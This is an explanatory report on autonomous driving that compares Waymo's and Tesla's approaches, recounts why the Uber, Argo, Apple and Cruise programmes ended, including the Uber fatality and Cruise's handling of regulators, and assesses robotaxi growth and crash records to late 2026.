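Waymo and Tesla disagree about sensors, maps and how much to trust a single learned model. Tesla's cars use cameras without lidar and do not depend on detailed maps made in advance. Elon Musk has argued that good enough software should need only cameras, because people drive with their eyes and roads are built for vision. In 2019 he called lidar "a fool's errand", while Waymo's co-chief executive takes the opposite view (Carscoops, *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand*, 2026). Musk has also argued that lidar and radar make a car less safe when their readings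 conflict with the cameras'.

Tesla's approach is attractive because the company can sell the same hardware to millions of drivers, collect data from their cars and send new software to all of them. If the approach works, Tesla will not have to map each city before opening a service there.

Waymo argues for using several kinds of sensor because they fail in different conditions. Lidar measures shape and distance precisely, cameras read signs and the colours of lights, and radar measures speed and works in heavy rain or fog. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that the models' perception was much better with all three than when engineers removed one or more. He also said Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems, but they did not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates.

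Waymo also calls the idea of improving driver assistance until it can drive alone a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads this as aimed at Tesla. Waymo argues that a human supervisor hides problems that appear only when the car is fully responsible. Supervised miles can still be useful for training. Waymo's own scaling study used only human driving, and found that every 10 miles in which a model observed other road users were worth 2 to 3 miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. This gives some support to Tesla's plan to learn from its customers, though all the data came from Waymo's own cars and sensors.

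So far, the road record favours Waymo, which reports fewer than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. Tesla's robotaxi service is newer and smaller. But Waymo's record is for its whole system, so it cannot show that the car needs every sensor, map and check. Tests that removed sensors provide more direct evidence, although they come from Waymo and used models it designed for all three types of sensor.

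Some of Waymo's failures also had causes other than sensing. The car that drove into floodwater in April 2026 had detected the water. The system that checks each path cannot reject a path into a closed lane if the car has not recognised the closure. In both cases, better judgement might have helped more than another sensor, and Tesla is betting that larger learned models will provide it.

Cheap lidar has weakened one argument for using cameras alone. When a good unit cost $75,000, carmakers had to leave it out to sell a car that people could afford. Now that one costs a few hundred dollars, a carmaker can combine lidar, which Waymo uses, with end-to-end software like Tesla's.

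## Why did Uber, Argo, Apple and Cruise give up?

The Uber, Argo, Apple and Cruise programmes all had large budgets, and all ended between 2021 and 2024. Apple never took the safety driver out of its test cars, whereas Cruise was selling driverless rides in San Francisco little more than a year before General Motors stopped funding it. A single explanation, such as the technology being too hard, is therefore unlikely to fit all four.

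| Programme | Start and end | Money | Staff at the peak | Furthest point reached | Stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 2015 to January 2021 | About $2 billion | 1,200 | Passenger rides with a safety driver | To make Uber profitable sooner |
| Argo | 2016 to October 2022 | $3.6 billion committed | About 2,000 | Driverless rides for employees | Profits were too far off |
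| Apple | 2014 to February 2024 | More than $10 billion | About 2,000 | Road tests with a safety driver | None given in public |
| Cruise | 2013 to December 2024 | More than $10 billion | 3,800 | Driverless taxi service for the public | Cost, time and competition |

The sums are not fully comparable. Uber's is an estimate, Argo's is what Ford and Volkswagen committed, and Apple's includes the cost of designing a whole car.

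### Uber

Uber started its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, with 40 researchers in Pittsburgh. Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, called the technology "existential" for the company, because most of a fare goes to the driver and a competitor without drivers could charge much less. VentureBeat's *Uber's 250 autonomous cars have driven millions of miles* reports that Uber spent $230 million on research in 2016, $384 million in 2017 and $457 million in 2018. The last figure also covers flying cars, according to Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019). Uber's accounts show that the unit and some smaller projects lost $130 million in the last quarter of 2019 and $72 million in the last quarter of 2020. If those quarters were typical of their years, the total for 2016 to 2020 was about $2 billion, not counting the purchase of Otto.

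Uber tried to deploy quickly. In December 2016 its cars ran red lights in San Francisco, and the company blamed a safety driver for what turned out to be a software fault. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that Uber still planned to open a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018. In early 2018 its cars were missing a target of 13 miles between human interventions, while Waymo's were averaging almost 5,600, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*. Companies count interventions differently, but that cannot explain a more than 400-fold gap.

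The Arizona team had another reason to hurry. Dara Khosrowshahi, who replaced Kalanick in 2017, had considered closing the unit and was due to visit in April 2018. The team wanted to give him a ride with no interventions, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Boing Boing (2018).

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes with a safety driver at the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct how the software classified her.

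| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Would stay still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Would drive along the next lane, or stay still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Would stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Would ride along the next lane |
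| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency, but held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The car's sensors detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

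The one-second delay was also deliberate. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason, so in an emergency the software waited while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. It did not warn the safety driver that it was waiting. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the car would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe.

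The delay probably mattered a great deal. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 *g* on that road. Allowing 0.2 seconds for the brakes to take hold, a car that started braking that hard 1.2 seconds before impact would have hit Herzberg at roughly 15 mph instead of 39. Uber's software could not have braked this way even without the delay, because it also limited how quickly braking could increase.

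Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars interfered with each other and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulations assumed its sensors worked perfectly.

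The remaining protection was the safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television show. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone, and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

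But Uber had made this failure more likely. The job was monotonous. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and this driver had completed it 73 times. In autumn 2017 Uber stopped seating a second employee beside the driver so that it could run more cars, although some employees objected. It had a camera pointed at each driver but rarely checked the recordings, even though its few checks had caught 18 drivers using phones in less than a year. The unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

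Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, who ran Uber's self-driving truck operations, wrote to warn senior managers that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, according to *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018). Uber's records list only 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over the previous 18 months, and in most of those another vehicle had hit the Uber. Miller's count may have included minor damage and crashes with a human driving.

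The NTSB blamed an "inadequate safety culture" and did not name the December deadline as a cause. The evidence for schedule pressure is the newspaper accounts and Uber's decision to remove the second person, which Uber said it made so it could test more cars.

After the crash, Uber stopped testing for nine months. It returned in December 2018 with two people in each car, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then its engineers had removed the one-second delay, made the software keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, and got Volvo's emergency braking to work alongside their own system. They made these fixes within nine months, which suggests that the particular faults behind Herzberg's death were not unsolved research problems. Uber's intervention rate is better evidence that it was far from driverless operation.

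In December 2020 Uber agreed to transfer its self-driving unit to Aurora, which Chris Urmson had co-founded. Hu, Bellon and Lee (2020), in *Uber sells ATG self-driving business to Aurora at $4 billion*, note that investors had valued the unit at $7.25 billion a year earlier. Uber received no cash. It also invested $400 million in Aurora and ended up with 26% of the combined company, according to Chapman and Hull (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*. Uber presented the deal as a way to become profitable sooner, which the pandemic had made more urgent. By the company's adjusted measure, its ride business earned $293 million in the last quarter of 2020, down from $742 million a year before.

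### Argo

Argo had no fatal crash or dispute with regulators before it closed. Bryan Salesky, who had worked on Boss, and Peter Rander, who had worked at Uber's self-driving unit, founded it in Pittsburgh in late 2016. Ford promised Argo $1 billion over five years. Volkswagen committed $2.6 billion, but only $1 billion of that was cash. The other $1.6 billion was the value Volkswagen put on its Munich self-driving unit, which it merged into Argo. The two carmakers had therefore committed only about $2 billion in cash.

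In 2020 Ford delayed its promised driverless ride service from 2021 to 2022. VentureBeat's *Uber sells off its self-driving division to autonomous car startup Aurora* mentions the delay in describing how the pandemic had disrupted the industry. In May 2022 Argo did begin driving without a safety driver in Miami and Austin, but only with its own employees as passengers. Members of the public could ride in its cars through Lyft with a safety driver aboard.

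Five months later, Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off" and that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself. Ford would instead spend the money on driver assistance, which it could sell in ordinary cars within a few years. Ford also disclosed that Argo had been unable to attract new investors, who could have allowed Ford to reduce its own share without closing the company.

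Ford recorded a $2.7 billion loss on its stake in Argo in the third quarter of 2022, which turned the quarter into a net loss of $827 million. The $2.7 billion is the drop in the stake's value in Ford's accounts, not the amount Ford spent on Argo, though people often quote it that way. Much of the loss reversed a $3.5 billion paper gain that Ford had booked on the same stake in 2020, when Volkswagen's investment implied a higher price for Argo.

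Farley's argument was more about business than software. He told analysts, correctly, that nobody had yet found a profitable way to run such a service at scale. Argo had shown that its cars could drive some routes without anyone at the wheel, but it had not shown that they were safe over millions of miles or that fares would cover their costs.

### Apple

Apple never announced a car, so apart from the testing data that California requires, most of what is known about its programme comes from journalists who spoke to employees. Companies testing there report disengagements, which are occasions when the software stops driving or a human takes over. In 2018 Apple reported one about every 1.1 miles, while Waymo reported one every 11,000 miles. Apple used an unusually broad definition that year, and its later figures were much better. In the year to November 2023 its cars drove about 450,000 miles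 in California, always with a safety driver. Apple never obtained a permit to test without one.

Apple's project, which employees called Titan, began in 2014 to build a complete car. In 2016 Apple cut staff and concentrated on the self-driving software, and in 2017 Tim Cook, its chief executive, confirmed that it was working on autonomous systems. By 2021 Apple was again planning a complete car, this time with no steering wheel or pedals, for 2025. In December 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple had settled for a car that would have a steering wheel and drive itself only on motorways, and had moved the date to 2026. By January 2024 Apple planned to offer driver assistance in 2028.

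In a little over two years, Apple had lowered its goal from something close to Level 5 to Level 2 and delayed the launch by three years. Other carmakers already sold Level 2 systems, so Apple was by then planning to enter a crowded market late, with a car that would reportedly cost close to $100,000.

Apple told staff on 27 February 2024 that it was ending its car project. Bloomberg reported that almost 2,000 people worked on it and that executives doubted the car could earn Apple's usual profit margins. The New York Times put the total cost at more than $10 billion. It is unclear how much of that went on self-driving rather than on the body, the interior and the other parts of a car that Apple had never made.

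### Cruise

Cruise got much further than the other three. Kyle Vogt and Dan Kan founded it in 2013, and GM bought it in 2016. It began giving the public driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, and in August 2023 California allowed it to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. That year Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, said Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The Nissan's driver drove off. The Cruise car then pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath it and injured her severely.

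Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car had tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian accurately before the first collision. But after the car hit her, it classified the frontal impact as a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over to the edge of the road instead of stopping at once. A mapping error contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. Cruise corrected the software and filed a recall in November.

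Cruise's account to regulators did more damage than the software fault. Its leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning, and more than 100 employees knew before the company met officials from the city, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and NHTSA. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. In findings that Cruise published in January 2024, the firm found that staff played or tried to play a 45-second video of the whole event but never described the dragging aloud, because they assumed that officials would notice it and ask questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably stopped the officials from seeing the video properly.

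The DMV disagreed about the video, maintaining that it had seen only part of the accident, without the dragging, according to software engineer Luu's notes on the lawyers' report. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* recounts that the Public Utilities Commission, California's other robotaxi regulator, accused Cruise of concealing details of the crash for more than two weeks.

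Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to officials, and a fixation on correcting early media reports that Cruise's car, rather than the Nissan, had caused the accident. Cruise kept giving journalists the incomplete version even after its managers had watched the full video.

There are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. First, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise and that its report omits GM's internal discussions. Second, the finding on intent concerned the spoken briefings, whereas it was Cruise's written report to NHTSA that left out the dragging. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report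 to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 fine, on top of $1.5 million to NHTSA.

Cruise stopped all driving nationwide. Both founders resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and then cut about 900 of its 3,800 jobs, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. In 2024 it resumed testing in a few cities with safety drivers but never returned to driverless service.

On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year (GM, 2024). Barra told analysts that running a robotaxi fleet was expensive and "not our core business" (*GM to exit loss making Cruise robotaxi business*, Cyprus Mail, 2024). Vogt called GM "a bunch of dummies" after the announcement.

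Cruise's losses help to explain GM's decision. According to GM (2025), Cruise made an operating loss of $3.48 billion in 2023, or about $9.5 million a day, and $3.04 billion in 2024. It reported revenue of $257 million in 2024, but GM cancelled out $256 million of automotive revenue as sales within the group, so Cruise appears to have earned almost nothing from outsiders that year. KQED reported that Cruise's operating losses over its life were more than $10 billion, on revenue of less than $500 million, and that revenue should not be assumed to be taxi fares.

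### How much was technology, safety or money?

Apple is the clearest case of a company failing to solve the driving problem, since it kept lowering its goal and still could not reach it. Uber was also far behind when Herzberg died. Neither company managed to build a driverless taxi with billions of dollars and a thousand or more staff. But Waymo was running a driverless service in San Francisco when Cruise lost its permits and when Apple gave up, so driverless taxis were possible by then.

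Safety management broke down at both Uber and Cruise, but in different ways. Uber removed protections while its software was still immature. Cruise's worst failure was how its managers dealt with officials after an accident that another driver had started. The evidence that a schedule caused the breakdown is stronger for Uber. Cruise was expanding fast, and two months before the accident the DMV made it halve its San Francisco fleet after a crash with a fire engine. But any evidence of pressure from its owner, GM, would appear mainly in the GM discussions that Quinn Emanuel left out.

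Neither accident directly ended a programme. Uber kept its unit for almost three more years, and GM kept paying for Cruise for 14 months. Each parent company gave up its programme because it wanted to spend less, and Ford and Volkswagen made the same choice about Argo without an accident.

It is harder to say whether GM would have continued without the accident. Ford's withdrawal a year earlier suggests that carmakers were already losing patience. But Cruise spent 2024 rebuilding while Waymo expanded, so the "increasingly competitive" market that GM complained about was partly a result of the suspension. NBC Washington's *From growth to gone* quotes an analyst who thought most investors had already stopped counting Cruise as part of GM's value. The accident probably brought forward a decision that GM would have faced anyway unless Cruise's losses had started to shrink.

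The size of the parent company also mattered. Cruise's operating loss in 2024 was about half of GM's net income of $6.0 billion. Alphabet earned about $100 billion that year, so it could treat the $4.4 billion loss at the division that includes Waymo as a minor expense, even though that loss was bigger than Cruise's. Size does not explain why Apple stopped, because Apple was about as profitable as Alphabet and could have afforded to continue. A more likely reason is a lack of technical progress or of a car worth selling.

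Companies also have an interest in explaining a shutdown in a way that reflects well on them. "Not our core business" sounds better than "we lost our permits", and it was easier for Ford to announce Farley's judgement that profits were far away than it would have been to say that Argo had fallen behind Waymo. The stated reasons are consistent with the accounts, but they are probably incomplete.

### What survived

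Much of the work continued under other owners. Uber's self-driving unit brought 1,200 people to Aurora, which had only 600 of its own (Crowe, 2020, *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era*). Aurora acquired the whole unit, including its patents, and then concentrated on trucks. Uber kept its stake in Aurora and later returned to the field by investing in other companies' robotaxis.

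Ford hired about 550 former Argo employees for a new subsidiary, Latitude AI, to develop driver assistance, while Salesky and Rander started a self-driving truck company, Stack AV. Apple moved many of its car project's engineers to generative AI. In 2019, it had bought the struggling self-driving start-up Drive.ai.

GM merged Cruise's engineers with the team behind Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system for motorways, but laid off about half of Cruise's remaining staff in February 2025. That October it announced that a Cadillac due in 2028 would let drivers take their eyes off the road on motorways.

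## How far had driverless service spread by December 2026?

By October 2026, Waymo was selling more than 500,000 driverless rides a week in 15 American cities, about half its goal of a million a week by the end of the year. Tesla, Amazon's Zoox and several Chinese companies also run driverless cars. But driverless cars account for only about one in every 10,000 miles driven in the United States.

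### Waymo's growth

| Date | Rides a week | Driverless miles so far | Vehicles | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | 100 (Waymo's aim) | – | – | 1 |
| First half of 2023 | 10,000 | 1 million | – | – |
| Spring 2025 | 250,000 | – | 1,500 | 4 |
| September 2025 | – | 127 million | – | 5 |
| December 2025 | – | 170.7 million | – | 5 |
| February to March 2026 | over 400,000 | 220.6 million | – | 6 |
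| June 2026 | – | 271.3 million | 3,871 | – |
| October 2026 | over 500,000 | – | 4,000 | 15 |

Waymo's weekly rides doubled about every five months between May 2023 and April 2025. eWeek calculated that Waymo could reach a million a week by early 2026 at that rate, but the next doubling took about a year and a half. Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, an average of about 290,000 a week. To reach its target, it would have to double its October total by the end of the year. The ride counts for 2023 and 2025 come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and the mileage for September 2025 comes from CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025).

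The fleet has also grown slowly since the spring. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo wanted 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026. In October it had 4,000, about 200 more than the number it recalled in May.

The number of cities has risen much faster, from 6 in February to 15 in October, though Waymo had talked of more than 20 additional cities in 2026. Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, bringing the total to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Las Vegas seems to be the fifteenth. Most of the new services are small. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a Bloomberg table that lists more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. The eight cities that Waymo had opened since February had only about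 500 cars in total, and some had a few dozen each.

Herger's headline estimate of 4 million rides a month is almost certainly too high. It starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, but all of California had 1.53 million in September, Waymo's busiest month there so far. Half a million rides a week is about 2.2 million a month.

California publishes the most detailed figures. According to Hubbard, weekly rides there reached 330,400 in April, fell to about 315,000 in June and 288,000 in July and August, and then jumped to 357,000 in September. Waymo's largest market therefore grew by only 8% from April to September. The summer dip coincided with a pause in freeway rides.

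### The freeway suspension

Waymo stopped its freeway rides twice in 2026, both times because its cars had driven into roadworks. The first pause followed the incidents in the Bay Area on 18 May. After the June recall, Waymo began to bring freeway rides back at the end of July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

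California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", mainly because they had repeatedly driven into zones where people were working. The ban applied only to California, but Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo was still testing on freeways with safety drivers and would not say how long the suspension would last. The state will lift the ban only when Waymo shows it has corrected the fault.

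Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and noted that nobody was hurt on Route 101. But in its June recall report, it had already described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones, so "isolated" is hard to defend. As with the school buses, Waymo installed a fix and its cars made the same kind of mistake again within months.

A city service can operate without using freeways, but it loses some of its highest-fare trips, because airport journeys and trips between suburbs take much longer on ordinary streets. Rides in California averaged 3.93 miles in the second quarter, when the first pause in freeway service began, and 4.25 miles in the third, even though freeway service resumed only partway through that quarter.

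### Tesla

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin opened in June 2025 with safety monitors aboard and began giving some rides without them in January 2026. Only the rides without monitors count as driverless. Tesla added Dallas and Houston in April, Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, and Fort Worth and San Antonio in November. Its service in the San Francisco Bay Area still has a safety driver in every car.

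By October 2026, Tesla's cars had driven more than 3.3 million miles without a supervisor aboard. Electrek reported that month that they had covered 558,000 miles in their best week, about a sixth of the total, so the service was growing very fast. But Waymo's cars had covered about seven times that distance each week in the spring.

Other measures make Tesla look closer to Waymo, or even ahead. Tesla's eight driverless areas cover about 1,620 square miles, including 690 in Austin. Waymo's covered at least 1,590 in September, by the figures Herger reproduces, and it added nearly 250 more in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). But a company can serve a large area with few cars, and reviewers of Tesla's service in Austin complained of long waits.

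In November, Tesla also passed Waymo in the number of driverless vehicles registered in Texas. By 4 December it had 1,958, including 1,224 Cybercabs. A registered car is allowed to carry passengers, but it may not be doing so. Waymo had 1,297 vehicles registered in November, but two months earlier only about 500 were in service in its four Texas cities, according to Bloomberg's table.

It is too early to judge how safe Tesla's driverless cars are. In January 2026, Electrek estimated that Tesla's robotaxis, which then nearly always carried monitors, crashed about once every 55,000 miles. It estimated that human drivers crash about once every 200,000 miles, counting unreported crashes. The robotaxi rate is poor for supervised cars, but it is based on few crashes and old software. By October, Tesla had also driven fewer than the 3.9 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a company needs,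 at minimum, to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. NHTSA is investigating complaints that Tesla's robotaxis ignore speed limits in school zones.

### Zoox, the Chinese companies and trucks

Zoox builds a box-shaped vehicle with seats that face each other and no steering wheel. The company began offering free public rides in Las Vegas in September 2025 and started charging in August 2026, so by December it had only a few months of evidence about what people would pay.

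Baidu was providing about as many driverless rides as Waymo in late 2025. It reported 3.1 million in the third quarter, or about 240,000 a week, and more than 250,000 a week in October. Most were in Chinese cities, where fares are much lower than in the United States, so Baidu would earn much less than Waymo from the same number of rides.

Pony.ai and WeRide had smaller fleets. In November 2025 Pony.ai had 961 robotaxis and planned to have over 3,000 by the end of 2026. WeRide had about 750 at the end of October 2025, and it began selling rides without a safety driver in Abu Dhabi that November. Chinese fleets can double in a year, so all three companies' fleets are probably much larger now.

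Trucks are much further behind. Aurora, the company that took over Uber's self-driving unit, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, and had covered about 100,000 miles that way by October. But within weeks of starting, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, Paccar. Aurora said the observer would not drive, but a person in that seat could still take over, so those trips were not strictly driverless. A fully loaded truck also takes much longer to stop than a car and spends most of its time on freeways, where Waymo has had the most trouble with roadworks.

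### How does Waymo's crash record compare with human drivers'?

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million driverless miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, compares crash rates for Waymo and human drivers across 11 types of crash. According to eWeek, Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians. Waymo now uses much the same method for a public data page, which covers 271.3 million miles to the end of June 2026.

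The comparison works in five steps.

1. Waymo's crashes come from its reports to NHTSA. A federal order requires it to report even minor collisions. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. The comparison therefore leaves out minor bumps and counts only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag.
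2. The human rate comes from police records and estimates of miles driven. It includes only passenger vehicles in the same cities, and only on the kinds of road where Waymo operates, except freeways.
3. The researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, but they do not adjust the rates for airbags or serious injuries.
4. They then weight the human rate by district. If Waymo does a large share of its driving in a dangerous part of town, that part counts for more in the benchmark.
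5. They compare crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Waymo's crashes, against the number expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | about 183 against 1,024 |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | about 80 against 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | about 3 against 58 |

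The last column follows from the differences Waymo publishes. The injury result is based on a large number of crashes and has changed little over time. At 7.1 million miles, Waymo's researchers found an 85% reduction from only about three crashes.

The 95% figure for serious injuries is less certain, partly because it is based on only three crashes. Waymo's long-run rate could easily be about three times as high, which would lower the reduction relative to human drivers to 85%. Waymo also relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and it marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If five such cases later turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 86%.

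Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the type of crash. Over the miles its cars drove, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. But Waymo had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of only 48%. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them another vehicle probably hit the Waymo from behind. Better software can prevent only some of these, though braking less abruptly or stopping in better places would probably help.

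#### Independent checks and criticism

Waymo's researchers chose the benchmark and the adjustments, and the company supplied the mileage, so the obvious objection is that Waymo is assessing itself. Waymo answers that the crash reports are public and that it publishes a list of the ones it used, so anyone can repeat the calculation. It also argues that NHTSA can take action if a company leaves crashes out.

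Better evidence came in July 2026, when IIHS published its own study comparing about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. The researchers read the descriptions of Waymo's crashes and kept those that a person would typically have reported to the police, which left 64 (Carrier Management, 2026). Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate overall and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own 82%, though IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles.

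The two studies disagree about individual cities.

| City | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

IIHS had little data for Austin, so that result means very little. San Francisco is harder to explain, because it is Waymo's best city in one study and its second worst in the other. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the cause may be differences in which crashes count as reportable. If San Francisco's police record fewer minor crashes than police elsewhere, the human crash rate there would look too low, and so would Waymo's advantage. That would affect injury crashes less. But Waymo's own benchmark for San Francisco is unusually high, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles against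 1.95 in Phoenix, partly because of the weighting by district. The true difference in San Francisco could lie well between the two studies' figures.

Streetsblog USA also objects that human drivers set far too low a standard. The human average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. The average driver is the right comparison for estimating what happens when a Waymo replaces an average car. But a regulator might reasonably hold a machine that never drinks or gets tired to a tougher benchmark, such as a sober, attentive driver in a modern car. Waymo welcomed the IIHS study as confirmation of its own findings, but that does not answer this objection.

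Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records include only vehicles that were hit. This treats both sides alike, but it favours Waymo if its cars cause more crashes without being hit than human drivers do. The freeway crash described earlier, in which a driver swerved around a stopped Waymo, would not appear in these figures if nothing touched the Waymo. The benchmark also covers only ordinary streets, so the record is little evidence of whether Waymo's cars are safe on freeways.

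IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had published its mileage. We can't assume that Waymo's results apply to Tesla, Zoox or Baidu. CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds* reports that IIHS considers current reporting rules inadequate for monitoring driverless cars at scale.

### What still limits the service

Waymo has to prepare each city before it can carry passengers there. The usual first steps are to map the streets and test its cars with specialist drivers at the wheel (Digital Journal, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). In September, Waymo's service areas covered less than 0.05% of US land. They contained a much larger share of the population, but Waymo often covers only part of each city it serves.

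Regulators can also approve a much larger area than a company serves. In August, California approved Waymo's expansion across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego. The area that Waymo lists in its reports to the state then more than tripled, to 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties. Hubbard treats the listed area as a statement of where Waymo intends to operate, because the published data do not show where the rides took place.

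Weather is another limit. Nearly all of Waymo's cities have mild winters. Denver is the main exception, and Waymo opened there in September 2026, so this is its first winter carrying the public in that city. Heavy rain also remains a problem, as the flood recall in the spring showed.

#### Remote assistance

Remote staff helped Waymo's cars about 4 times for every 100 rides in California in the third quarter. That is far less labour than the one overseer per car that Brooks thought possible. The quarter's 161,824 stops come to about 1.2 a minute. If each took five minutes of someone's time, about six people on duty around the clock could have handled the average load for a fleet of more than 2,000 cars.

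The real number of staff must be higher, because requests come in bursts, as they did in the San Francisco power cut. The state's figures also count only stops, so they may leave out questions that staff answered while a car was moving. But even ten times as many people would be few compared with the thousands of drivers that the same number of ordinary taxis would need. Remote assistance is therefore more of a safety and reliability problem than a cost problem. Requests increase with the distance the cars drive, with or without passengers.

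#### Empty miles

Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a rider in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second quarter. Total mileage rose by 18% to 33.3 million, but the number of rides fell by 3%. So Waymo spent more on electricity, tyres and cleaning while collecting slightly fewer fares.

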